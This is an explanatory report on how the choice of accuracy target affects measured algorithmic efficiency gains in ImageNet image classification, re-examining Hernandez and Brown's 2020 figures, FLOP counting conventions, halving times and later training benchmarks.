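# How the choice of accuracy target changes measured efficiency gains in image classification

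## How is an efficiency gain at a fixed accuracy measured?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that names the object in a photograph. Training a network means adjusting its weights over many passes through a collection of labelled pictures, and the compute used is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Newer training methods generally need fewer operations than older ones to reach the same accuracy. To measure this progress in algorithms separately from progress in chips, researchers fix an accuracy, train an old and a new network until each reaches it, and compare the number of operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the standard example, found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019. The same pair of networks may give a different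 figure at another accuracy, or no figure if one of them cannot reach it.

Most papers report a new accuracy record, but Hernandez and Brown point out that records are hard to add together. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are about five points, and a record may owe more to more computation than to a better idea. Holding accuracy constant lets researchers compare neural networks much as computer scientists compare sorting algorithms, by the number of operations each one needs to finish the same job.

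### ImageNet and the networks

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into 21,841 categories. Efficiency measurements use a smaller part of it, chosen as a common benchmark by the organisers of an annual recognition contest. Since 2012, this part has contained 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers commonly score their networks on the validation images, as Hernandez and Brown did. Researchers continued to use the dataset after the contest's classification track ended in 2017.

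Each photograph has a single label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, and the image alone doesn't determine which of the two is the label. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess is correct. AlexNet as first published scored about 63% on top-1 and 83% on top-5, so a target of 80% is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

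A few networks recur in these measurements. All of them are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and pass the results through a series of layers.

- AlexNet won the 2012 contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced it, describes five convolutional layers and 60 million weights.
- VGG (2014) is a much deeper stack of small filters, accurate for its time and very expensive to run.
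- GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, splits its layers into parallel branches, a design that its authors drew from the idea of sparse connections.
- ResNet won in 2015. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version.
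- ShuffleNet (2017) is a small network for mobile devices, with sparser connections in place of some of the densest and costliest filters.
- EfficientNet (2019) is a family of networks, from b0 upwards, whose designers found the basic layout by automated search and then enlarged depth, width and image resolution together.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists contest winners whose top-5 error fell from 16.4% for AlexNet to 6.7% for GoogLeNet and 3.57% for ResNet. These figures are for contest entries, and the ResNet entry averaged several networks, so they are not the accuracies at which anyone has compared training compute.

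### Counting the compute of a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. For a target accuracy *a*, the training compute is

C(a) = 3 × F × N × E(a)

where F is the number of FLOPs the network performs on one image in the forward pass (from pixels to guess), N is the number of images per epoch, and E(a) is the number of epochs until accuracy first reaches *a*.

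The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the backward pass computes how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Each of these computations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the two passes together take about three times as much work as the forward pass alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, went through a simple network layer by layer and found an exception only in the first layer, where the backward pass takes only as much work as the forward pass because there is no earlier layer to pass a signal back to.

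Hernandez and Brown set their main target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of an AlexNet trained with modern open-source code. Here is the formula applied to both ends of their comparison:

| Network | Forward FLOPs per image | Times 3 | Times 1.28 million images | Epochs to 79.1% | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.77 billion | 2.31 billion | 2.96 × 10^15 | 90 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
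| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 billion | 1.17 billion | 1.50 × 10^15 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^15 |

Dividing the first total by the second gives 44. Most of this gain comes from the number of epochs, which falls by a factor of 22.5, while the compute per image only halves.

Hernandez and Brown's appendix contains two errors that matter when checking these totals. The printed formula omits the factor of 3, although the numbers include it. The appendix also lists the totals as 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0 under the heading "teraflop/s-days", but these figures are in units of 10^15 FLOP. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP. OpenAI's public tracker, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, gives the correct conversions, 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0.

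Counting conventions differ too. Much of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. He et al. count that pair of operations as one FLOP and get 3.8 billion for ResNet-50, close to the 3.86 billion in Hernandez and Brown's table. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts about two FLOPs for each connection in the network. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the difference in convention probably explains much of the gap. The ratio stays the same if both networks are counted the same way, because the doubling cancels, as do the factor of 3 and the number of images.

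The formula covers only the final training run, not failed attempts, tuning, or the automated search that produced EfficientNet's layout. Researchers count operations rather than dollars when they want to isolate the algorithm's effect, so the measure also excludes chip prices and how efficiently the software uses the chips. Training data must stay fixed too, since extra images could raise accuracy without any improvement in the method. OpenAI's tracker allowed only ImageNet images as training data, though these could be automatically altered.

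### The efficiency multiplier and the halving time

The efficiency multiplier is the older method's compute at the target divided by the newer method's compute at the same target:

M(a) = C_old(a) / C_new(a)

The multiplier M(*a*) has a value for each accuracy *a* that both methods can reach, but newspaper-style summaries ("44 times more efficient") leave out the accuracy. The multiplier can also be below 1. Although VGG-11, the 11-layer VGG, is newer and more accurate than AlexNet, it used more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It needed only 12 epochs, but each image took 7.98 billion FLOPs, about ten times AlexNet's figure, so its multiplier at that target is 0.72.

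To turn a multiplier into a speed, one asks how many halvings of cost it contains and spreads them over the time between the two methods. If *t* is the number of months between them,

halving time = t / log₂ M(a)

OpenAI's tracker lists AlexNet under June 2012 and EfficientNet under May 2019, 84 months apart. A 44-fold reduction in compute is 5.46 halvings (log₂ 44), or one about every 15.4 months, which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. The halving time is more sensitive to the multiplier M when M is small. Over the same 84 months, doubling M from 44 to 88 shortens the halving time from 15.4 months to 13, while doubling it from 2 to 4 shortens it from 84 months to 42. At M = 1, compute has not fallen, so there is no halving time.

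### Learning curves and cost curves

The epoch count E(a) usually comes from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the epochs or compute used so far in one training run. E(a) is the epoch at which the curve first reaches the target accuracy a. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, the plain-language companion to the 2020 paper, describes an efficiency gain as a "slice of the learning curves" that every experiment produces anyway. One run per network is therefore enough to measure the epochs or compute needed for every accuracy up to the highest it reached.

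A curve showing the least compute a method needs to reach each accuracy is harder to get than a learning curve, because each accuracy needs a run planned for its own length. The planned length matters because it determines when training lowers the learning rate, the size of the steps by which it changes the weights. Large steps make quick early progress but keep the network from settling, and accuracy climbs when the steps shrink. A run meant only to reach 79% would shrink them early and stop. In a run planned for 90 epochs, the steps are still large at that point, so the network passes 79% later than it could have. A learning curve therefore gives only an upper bound on the least compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

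The bound can be loose because measured efficiency depends on the learning-rate schedule. Hernandez and Brown used 90-epoch runs for the networks they trained themselves. At first, many of these reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Replacing the sudden cuts with a smooth decline often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four for the same networks, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. EfficientNet's figure also needed an adjustment. Its b0 model reached the target in four epochs, before the usual five epochs of warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, would have finished. EfficientNet's developers therefore supplied results from training with one epoch of warm-up.

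Measured compute probably exceeds the minimum needed to reach the target by more for the newer networks than for AlexNet. AlexNet reaches 79.1% accuracy at the end of its planned run, when its learning rate has been fully lowered, while the newer networks pass that mark early in theirs. Hernandez and Brown argue on similar grounds that tuning the newer networks for this target could only increase the gain. Even if one method's true advantage over another were constant, the measured multiplier could change with the target because the readings come from different stages of the runs.

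### When the target makes no difference

On a logarithmic compute axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so dividing a method's cost by ten moves its whole curve sideways by a fixed distance. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same geometry for the speed of finished networks: on a logarithmic time axis, imperfect use of the hardware shifts the accuracy curve sideways, by an amount that can vary with the size of the network. For training compute the distance between two cost curves at accuracy *a* is

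log C_old(a) − log C_new(a) = log M(a)

The measured efficiency gain is the same for every accuracy target only if the two resource-use curves are the same distance apart at every accuracy.

The curves are parallel only if the same improvement in accuracy multiplies both methods' compute by the same factor. Nothing in the way networks learn guarantees this. Suppose that halving the error rate multiplies the old method's compute by 16 and the new method's by only 4. Each halving then multiplies M, the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, by 16/4, or 4, and the measured gain grows for as long as the pattern holds.

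The invented figures below compare an old method with two newer ones, P and Q, which both appeared 84 months later. Compute is in units of 10^15 FLOP.

| Target accuracy | Old method | Method P | M for P | Method Q | M for Q | Halving time for Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 20 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 84 months |
| 75% | 60 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 42 months |
| 80% | 240 | 24 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 25 months |
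| 85% | 1,200 | 120 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 17 months |
| 90% | never reached | 900 | none | 80 | none | none |

P's curve is parallel to the old one up to 85%, so any target in that range gives the same tenfold gain. Q's curve is not parallel to the old one, so its gain depends on the target. A researcher who measured only at 80% would find P and Q equally efficient, but P is five times as efficient as Q at 70%, and Q is three times as efficient as P at 85%.

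Both new methods beat the old one at every target in the table, but this is a weaker property than having learning curves parallel to the old one's. Hernandez and Brown noticed that some real learning curves dominate others in this way. GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of training compute they plotted, and so was ResNet-50 compared with VGG-11. Dominance keeps M above 1 wherever both networks reach the target, but it doesn't limit how much M varies. Q's multiplier, for example, ranges from 2 to 30.

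In the last row, the old method's curve ends below the 90% target. P and Q both reach 90%, using very different amounts of compute, but neither has a multiplier or a halving time because there is no compute figure for the old method to divide by theirs.

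## What gains were measured at AlexNet-level and ResNet-50-level accuracy?

Hernandez and Brown measured sixteen networks at AlexNet-level accuracy but only two at ResNet-50-level accuracy (92.9% top-5). The compute needed to reach the lower target fell 44-fold in seven years, and the compute needed to reach the higher one fell, by their account, tenfold in four years. They reported nearly identical halving times, 16 months for the lower target and 17 for the higher. The figures for the higher target call for more caution because the published multiplier, time span and halving time are inconsistent with each other.

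### How the 2020 study compared networks

Papers that introduce new networks don't all test them the same way, so Hernandez and Brown retrained fifteen of the sixteen networks themselves. Most of the code came from the example models of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. For ShuffleNet and MobileNet, they used other public implementations.

All fifteen networks trained for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, in this case 256. Momentum, the share of the previous adjustment carried into the next, was 0.9, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, was 0.0001. GoogLeNet and VGG started from a learning rate of 0.01 because they predate batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale during training. Newer networks started from 0.1. AlexNet's learning rate was cut tenfold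 every 30 epochs, as in its original schedule, while the learning rate of the others declined smoothly by a factor of 1,000.

The training settings were mostly the ones PyTorch suggests. To check them, Hernandez and Brown trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with three starting learning rates and three amounts of total learning-rate decay. The suggested combination did best, and they didn't repeat the search for the other networks. They measured each network's accuracy on one central 224-by-224-pixel crop of each validation image. Some retrained networks ended below their published accuracy. GoogLeNet, for example, reached 88.0% top-5 accuracy instead of 89.9%. The two accuracy targets, 79.1% for AlexNet and 92.9% for ResNet-50, match the accuracy PyTorch lists for its own example models. The retrained copies of both scored 0.1 percentage points lower.

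The sixteenth network is EfficientNet, whose epoch counts came from its developers, so the newest network in both comparisons trained outside the common settings.

### The 44-fold gain at AlexNet-level

Six networks in turn held the record for reaching 79.1% accuracy with the least training compute. The dates, compute and multipliers below come from OpenAI's public tracker. The last column is calculated from the dates and multipliers.

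| Network | Date | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | Efficiency multiplier | Halving time since AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | none |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 | 17 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 | 14 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 | 16 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 | 15 months |

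GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more FLOPs per epoch. ShuffleNet's gain was split more evenly, with 3.8 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times fewer FLOPs per epoch.

Networks with higher final accuracy didn't reliably need less compute to reach AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1%). ResNet-50, which defines the higher target, beat GoogLeNet's final accuracy by almost five points in these runs but needed about twice as much compute to reach 79.1%. It therefore never held the efficiency record at the lower target, and it reduced compute relative to AlexNet by a factor of only 2.2. Wide ResNet-50, a version with wider layers, needed more compute than AlexNet.

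Hernandez and Brown put the gain from hardware over the same seven years at 11-fold, using the original Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. They write that most researchers found the algorithmic gains "surprisingly high and regular". That regularity depends on measuring when a new record is set. GoogLeNet's record stood for 31 months, and then MobileNet and ShuffleNet both appeared within eleven weeks. The best multiplier just before MobileNet was still 4.3 after almost five years, a halving time of 28 months, but it reached 14 three months later.

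Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of a 44-fold gain was more likely too low than too high. The AlexNet code they used had better initial weights than the original, which lowered the measured compute needed to train AlexNet. Their estimate also excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and any gains AlexNet itself made over earlier methods. However, they calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 epochs, when the network was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy.

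Hernandez and Brown credited the gain to five ideas: sparser connections, batch normalisation, the shortcuts introduced with ResNet, automated search for network designs, and choosing a suitable network size. The evidence for how much each contributed is mostly indirect. The original work on batch normalisation had reported a 14-fold saving at the accuracy of an Inception network, a relative of GoogLeNet. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the network didn't learn at all. They warn that such gains may combine unpredictably, so multiplying the separate figures might not reproduce the total.

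### The check at ResNet-50-level

Hernandez and Brown raised the concern that the 16-month figure might hold only for an accuracy as modest as 79.1%, so they made what they called a "shallow investigation" at 92.9%. They compared ResNet-50 with the newer EfficientNet-b1 (the next size up from b0), which took 71 epochs to reach the target. They reported a tenfold gain in four years and a halving time of 17 months.

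The researchers were surprised that the two rates were so close. They had expected the rate to depend heavily on the level of performance, and they added that this "may still be the case". Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress*, a summary of the work by Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that the method is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold.

The reported figures for ResNet-50-level accuracy are also inconsistent. A tenfold reduction over 48 months is 3.32 halvings, or one every 14.4 months, not every 17. A halving time of 17 months would give a 7.1-fold reduction over the same period. OpenAI's tracker lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which is a reduction of about 23 times, but it gives the factor as 10.

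Both entries can be recalculated from published inputs. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) gives 0.70 billion FLOPs per image for b1, and Hernandez and Brown count 3.86 billion for ResNet-50. The calculation below assumes that ResNet-50 needs its whole 90-epoch run to reach its final accuracy. The two middle columns are recalculations from these inputs, not results published in either paper. All compute is in teraflop/s-days.

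| Network | FLOPs per image × epochs | Forward pass only | Forward and backward passes | Tracker entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 3.86 billion × 90 | 5.1 | 15.4 | 17 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 0.70 billion × 71 | 0.74 | 2.2 | 0.75 |

The tracker's figure for ResNet-50 is close to the count for both passes, while its figure for EfficientNet-b1 almost exactly matches the count for the forward pass alone. Most likely, someone included the factor of 3 for ResNet-50 but left it out for EfficientNet-b1. Mixing counting conventions wouldn't explain the gap, because counting each multiply-and-add pair as two operations, as OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does, would change the count by a factor of 2, not 3. The 2020 paper's appendix also contains an error, in the labelling of its units.

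Counting both passes for both networks gives a multiplier of 15.4 divided by 2.2, or about 7. Other counts for ResNet-50 change this slightly. Tan and Le's figure of 4.1 billion FLOPs gives 7.4, and the tracker's 17 teraflop/s-days gives 7.7. A sevenfold gain over four years implies a halving time of 17 months, so Hernandez and Brown probably calculated the halving time from the right multiplier but printed the wrong multiplier beside it.

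The source of the 10 is less clear. It equals the saving in FLOPs per image between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, which the same paper reports as an inference result. The number may have been carried over from that comparison by mistake, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

The time span is uncertain too. Hernandez and Brown count four years from ResNet to EfficientNet for training but three and a half for inference. The ResNet paper appeared in December 2015 and the EfficientNet paper in May 2019, which supports the shorter span. The tracker dates ResNet-50 to "1/10/2015", which is too early whether it means January or October. Here is the halving time for each combination:

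| Efficiency multiplier | Over 3.5 years | Over 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 (recalculated) | 15.0 months | 17.1 months |
| 10 (as reported) | 12.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 22.7 (ratio of tracker entries) | 9.3 months | 10.7 months |

The best reading of the gain at ResNet-50-level accuracy is sevenfold, not the published tenfold, with a halving time of 15 to 17 months. The published claim that the two targets gave similar rates still holds after this correction. Starting from the tracker's two compute figures leads to the wrong conclusion that progress was much faster at the higher target.

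### Gains in running the finished networks

Inference means running a network after training. Its cost per image doesn't depend on the number of epochs, so a comparison needs only the final accuracy of each network and the FLOPs of one forward pass. Hernandez and Brown made two such comparisons, again describing them as shallow:

- At AlexNet-level, ShuffleNet cut inference compute 18-fold in five years, a halving time of 15 months.
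- At ResNet-50-level, EfficientNet-b0 cut it tenfold in three and a half years, a halving time of 13 months.

The tenfold figure is about right at ResNet-50-level accuracy. ResNet-50 uses 3.86 billion FLOPs and EfficientNet-b0 uses 0.39 billion, a ratio of 9.9. Tan and Le use a slightly higher count for ResNet-50 and round the ratio to 11. They also report slightly higher top-5 accuracy for EfficientNet-b0, at 93.3% compared with 93.0% for ResNet-50.

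The 18-fold figure is a theoretical count from *ShuffleNet* (2017), which compares AlexNet with a half-width version of ShuffleNet at similar accuracy. The measured speed-up on a mobile processor was about 13-fold, because moving data in and out of memory also takes time. A 13-fold gain over five years would mean a halving time of 16 months. The ShuffleNet in the table of training records is the full-width version, which uses only 5.5 times fewer FLOPs per image than AlexNet. The rest of its 21-fold gain comes from needing fewer epochs.

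Hernandez and Brown took these results as a hint that training and inference improve at somewhat similar rates, but noted that they had far fewer data points for inference. The results also can't show much about the choice of target, since one comparison ends in 2017 and the other in 2019.

### How much two endpoints can show

The AlexNet-level comparison includes sixteen networks, enough to show when the compute required reached a new low and which designs failed to reduce it. The ResNet-50-level comparison includes only one old network and one new one. Nobody searched for other networks from the intervening years that reached 92.9% accuracy with little compute, so the result gives an average rate of improvement but doesn't show whether progress was steady.

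It is also unclear whether EfficientNet-b1 needed the least training compute in its family. The smaller b0 ends at 93.3%, so it can reach the target too. It uses little more than half as many FLOPs per image as b1, so it would have needed less compute if it reached the target within 127 epochs. Hernandez and Brown don't report how many epochs b0 needed. The sevenfold gain is therefore a lower bound on what was available in 2019, at least with ResNet-50 as the starting point.

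A small multiplier over a short period also makes the halving time more sensitive to measurement error. The learning-rate schedule alone changed the measurements so much that the multiplier could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction. At ResNet-50-level accuracy, measured over three and a half years, an error of that size would put the halving time anywhere from 11 to 23 months. At AlexNet-level accuracy, where the multiplier is larger and the period twice as long, the range would be 13 to 19 months. The one-month difference between the two published rates is far smaller than either range, and the true difference could be several months without the study being able to detect it.

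The two rates also cover different periods, 2012 to 2019 for AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1%) and 2015 to 2019 for ResNet-50-level accuracy (92.9%). When ResNet appeared in December 2015, GoogLeNet needed the least training compute to reach AlexNet-level accuracy. From then until EfficientNet, the compute needed fell about tenfold for the lower target and sevenfold for the higher one. Over those three and a half years, these gains give halving times of 12.5 and 15 months, so progress looks slightly slower at the higher target, but the difference is too small to rely on.

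The accuracy target makes a larger difference when the older network is held constant. ResNet-50 needs 20 times as much compute as EfficientNet-b0 to reach AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1%), but only 7 times as much as EfficientNet-b1 to reach ResNet-50-level accuracy (92.9%). Some of this difference arises because ResNet-50 is bigger than it needs to be for the lower target. When Hernandez and Brown reduced its depth, width and image resolution, it reached AlexNet-level accuracy with 2.1 times less compute, which would reduce the 20-fold gain to about 9-fold. The gain from one method to another can therefore differ between the two targets, even though the efficiency doubling times are similar, at 16 and 17 months.

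The check is limited, but it shows that efficiency gains did not disappear when the target rose from AlexNet-level accuracy to that of a good 2015 network. A halving time of four years at the higher target, for instance, would have required a multiplier of about 2, well below the range the inputs allow.

### Measurements since 2020

OpenAI wrote in 2020 that there were probably efficiency records it didn't know about, and it invited researchers to submit them. It added none to its tracker, which it last changed on 1 June 2020, and the tracker's image tables still ended with EfficientNet in 2025. As of 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the FLOP comparison at either accuracy target. Several later projects trained networks to nearly the same accuracy as ResNet-50, but most of them recorded training time or cost instead of FLOPs.

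DAWNBench was a Stanford University competition for the fastest and cheapest training to 93% top-5 accuracy, a tenth of a point above ResNet-50-level. According to Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the first entry cost $2,323 in October 2017. A September 2018 entry cost $12.60, the 184-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown mention, although they date it to 2017. By March 2020, when the listed results end, the price was $7.43, a 313-fold reduction in under two and a half years. Most of this can't be algorithmic progress in the sense used here. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of those chips all lower the price. The first entry also used ResNet-152, which needs 2.7 times as many FLOPs per image as the ResNet-50 used in the later entries.

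*ffcv ImageNet Training* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a new FLOP measurement. It kept the design of ResNet-50 and changed the training recipe. Each run had a schedule stretched to its own length, so together the runs show how much training compute each accuracy level requires, rather than how accuracy rises during a single run. ResNet-50 reached 92.7% top-5 accuracy in 32 epochs and 93.2% in 40, so the 92.9% target falls between the two.

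These epochs also took less compute than usual. The training images were 160 pixels wide for the first three-quarters of each run and 192 after that, instead of the usual 224. FLOPs grow with the square of image width, so an average epoch used about 57% as many as a full-size one. By this estimate, reaching ResNet-50-level accuracy took the equivalent of 18 to 23 full-size epochs instead of 90, a gain of four to five times with no change to the network. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because Leclerc and colleagues tested the network on each image together with its mirror image, which raises accuracy without adding training compute. Even so, this recipe needed roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute as EfficientNet-b1 had in 2019, so it wouldn't have set a new record on the tracker.

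*Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive*, a report by MosaicML, which developed software for efficient training, gives a larger gain in time. ResNet-50 reached 76.6% top-1 accuracy in 25.3 minutes instead of 180 on the same type of machine, a 7.1-fold speed-up. In Leclerc and colleagues' runs, 76.6% top-1 accuracy corresponded to 92.7% top-5 accuracy, so the target is close to ResNet-50-level. Part of the speed-up comes from loading images faster and arranging them better in memory, neither of which changes the number of FLOPs.

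AlgoPerf, a more recent benchmark, also sets a fixed accuracy target for ResNet-50, but it compares training algorithms by how long they take to reach set targets on several tasks, with the networks and hardware fixed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the 18 submissions to the first competition reliably reached the ResNet-50 target within the time allowed, and it used 97% of that time. For the next version, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) lists a target error of 22.569%, or about 77.4% top-1 accuracy, which is higher than the 76.0% that Tan and Le give for ResNet-50. The overall winner reached its target on six of nine tasks, but not on ResNet-50. These results compare current algorithms under a demanding time limit and don't include the 2012 or 2015 training methods,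 so they give no multiplier comparable to 44 or 7.

Without new measurements, researchers still rely on old ones. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month halving time measured at AlexNet-level accuracy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a nine-month halving time for ImageNet, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 by fitting a statistical model to published results.

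## How far does a small change in the target move the result?

If AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62 of 90, with top-5 accuracy at 78.8% instead of 79.1%, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold efficiency gain instead of 44-fold. Almost a third of the measured gain therefore depends on 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, a difference few users of the network would notice.

### The flat end of the learning curve

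Accuracy climbs quickly early in training and very slowly at the end. Where the learning curve is smooth, a small change in the target changes the epoch count by roughly

ΔE ≈ Δa / s

where Δa is the change in the target in percentage points and s is the slope of the curve at that point, in points per epoch. Over AlexNet's last 28 epochs the slope averaged about 0.011 points per epoch, so each tenth of a point cost about nine epochs, or a tenth of the whole run. A network that is still gaining a full point per epoch pays only a tenth of an epoch for the same improvement.

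The multiplier depends on both networks, so both slopes matter:

ΔM / M ≈ Δa × [1 / (s_old × E_old) − 1 / (s_new × E_new)]

For AlexNet, s × E is about 0.96 points, so lowering the target by 0.3 points removes about 31% of its compute. EfficientNet-b0 took four epochs to reach the target. Hernandez and Brown give no slope for it, but if it was gaining two points per epoch when it reached the target, its s × E would be 8 points, and the lower target would remove less than 4% of its compute. The multiplier would then be about 32, close to the 30 that Hernandez and Brown get by leaving EfficientNet's count unchanged.

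The imbalance arises because the target is the older network's final accuracy, where its curve is flattest. Fourteen of the fifteen newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy within 24 epochs. The exception was SqueezeNet, a very small network that needed 53 epochs and ended at only 80.6%.

The multiplier also depends directly on the length of the old training run. If AlexNet's developers had continued to epoch 135 for another tenth of a point of accuracy, and EfficientNet had still needed four epochs, the gain would have been 66-fold. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged the problem but saw no way to remove it without making the measurement much harder to explain. The halving time changes less than the multiplier does. Over 84 months, a 30-fold gain gives a halving time of 17 months, compared with 15.4 months for a 44-fold gain.

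When the target is close to a network's final accuracy, a tenth of a point can decide whether the network reaches it. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet finished at 79.0%, so it would have had no epoch count under a strict target of 79.1%. They avoided this by measuring how long each newer network took to match their copy's accuracy.

Rounding also makes the result less certain for the newer networks. Hernandez and Brown list whole epochs, and if they checked accuracy once per epoch, EfficientNet-b0 could have reached the target at any point after the third epoch and up to the end of the fourth. The multiplier would then lie between 44 and 59. At ResNet-50-level accuracy (92.9%), where EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs, the same rounding changes the result by little more than 1%.

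The accuracy curve flattens partly because it comes from a single long run. In Leclerc and colleagues' separately planned ResNet-50 runs, going from 92.7% to 93.2% top-5 accuracy took 25% more epochs, whereas AlexNet's last 0.3 points in a single run took 45% more. The networks and accuracies differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but using separately planned runs would probably make the efficiency multiplier less sensitive to small changes in the target.

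### Jumps caused by the learning-rate schedule

The slope rule fails where accuracy jumps. For example, a sudden cut in the learning rate can raise accuracy by several points within an epoch or two. Every target inside that jump then gives nearly the same epoch count, whatever the network's design.

This is why so many of Hernandez and Brown's networks crossed the target together at epoch 31 before the schedule was smoothed. Every network that crosses there needs 2.9 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, so these networks differ in measured efficiency only in their FLOPs per image.

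The two- to fourfold effect of smoothing could change how efficient an individual network looks. In the final counts, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 both reached the target at epoch 8 with the smooth schedule. If they had reached it at epoch 31, GoogLeNet's multiplier would have been 1.1 instead of 4.3, and ResNet-50's would have been 0.6 instead of 2.2, making ResNet-50 look less efficient than AlexNet.

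Final accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either schedule. Hernandez and Brown thought the simpler shape of the smoothed curves suggested that training for the best final accuracy may be fairly compatible with training for a lower target. That is plausible, but the size of the effect also shows that how early a model reaches the target depends heavily on the training recipe. Changing the schedule moved the result more than the 0.3-point change in AlexNet's target did.

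AlexNet kept its sudden cuts, and epoch 62 comes just after the second one. The network therefore probably gained much of its late accuracy in a jump and improved little over the remaining 28 epochs. If so, AlexNet would also reach targets somewhat below 78.8% in 60 to 62 epochs. Based on AlexNet's epoch count alone, the multiplier would stay near 30 across that range and then climb to 44 over the last 0.3 points.

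### When a small change reverses the ranking

When two methods are similarly efficient, a slightly different target can change which one appears more efficient. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, plots two ResNet-50 runs with final error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves cross several times, even after early training and even when the plot shows only the best result so far. One run leads for much of the time, and the other overtakes it near the end. A multiplier between these runs would switch between slightly above and slightly below 1 as the target moved.

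Small changes in the target don't always matter this much. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) examined how many training steps a network needs at different batch sizes. Modest changes in the target error moved the whole curve of steps against batch size up or down without changing its shape. On a logarithmic axis, such a shift multiplies every step count by the same factor, so the ratio between the step counts at two batch sizes stays the same.

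Those experiments compared a network with itself and relied on extensive tuning of the learning rate and other settings. The comparison between AlexNet and EfficientNet involves two very different networks and much less tuning, and it measures AlexNet at the end of its training run but EfficientNet near the beginning. There is little reason to expect its result to be as stable when the target changes slightly.

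### What counts as AlexNet-level accuracy

"AlexNet-level" can refer to several accuracies. Hernandez and Brown's 79.1% is the top-5 accuracy of a retrained network on one central crop of each image, but their appendix gives 83.0% as the original result. Erdil and Besiroglu use top-1 accuracy and put AlexNet at about 63%. The original paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists several error rates that could correspond to these numbers, and the table below converts them to accuracies.

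| Version of AlexNet | Images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 2010 contest, test | 62.5% | 83.0% |
| One network | 2012 contest, validation | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| Five networks combined | 2012 contest, validation | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| One network, pre-trained on a larger collection | 2012 contest, validation | 61.0% | 83.4% |
| Seven networks combined, with such pre-training | 2012 contest, validation | 63.3% | 84.6% |

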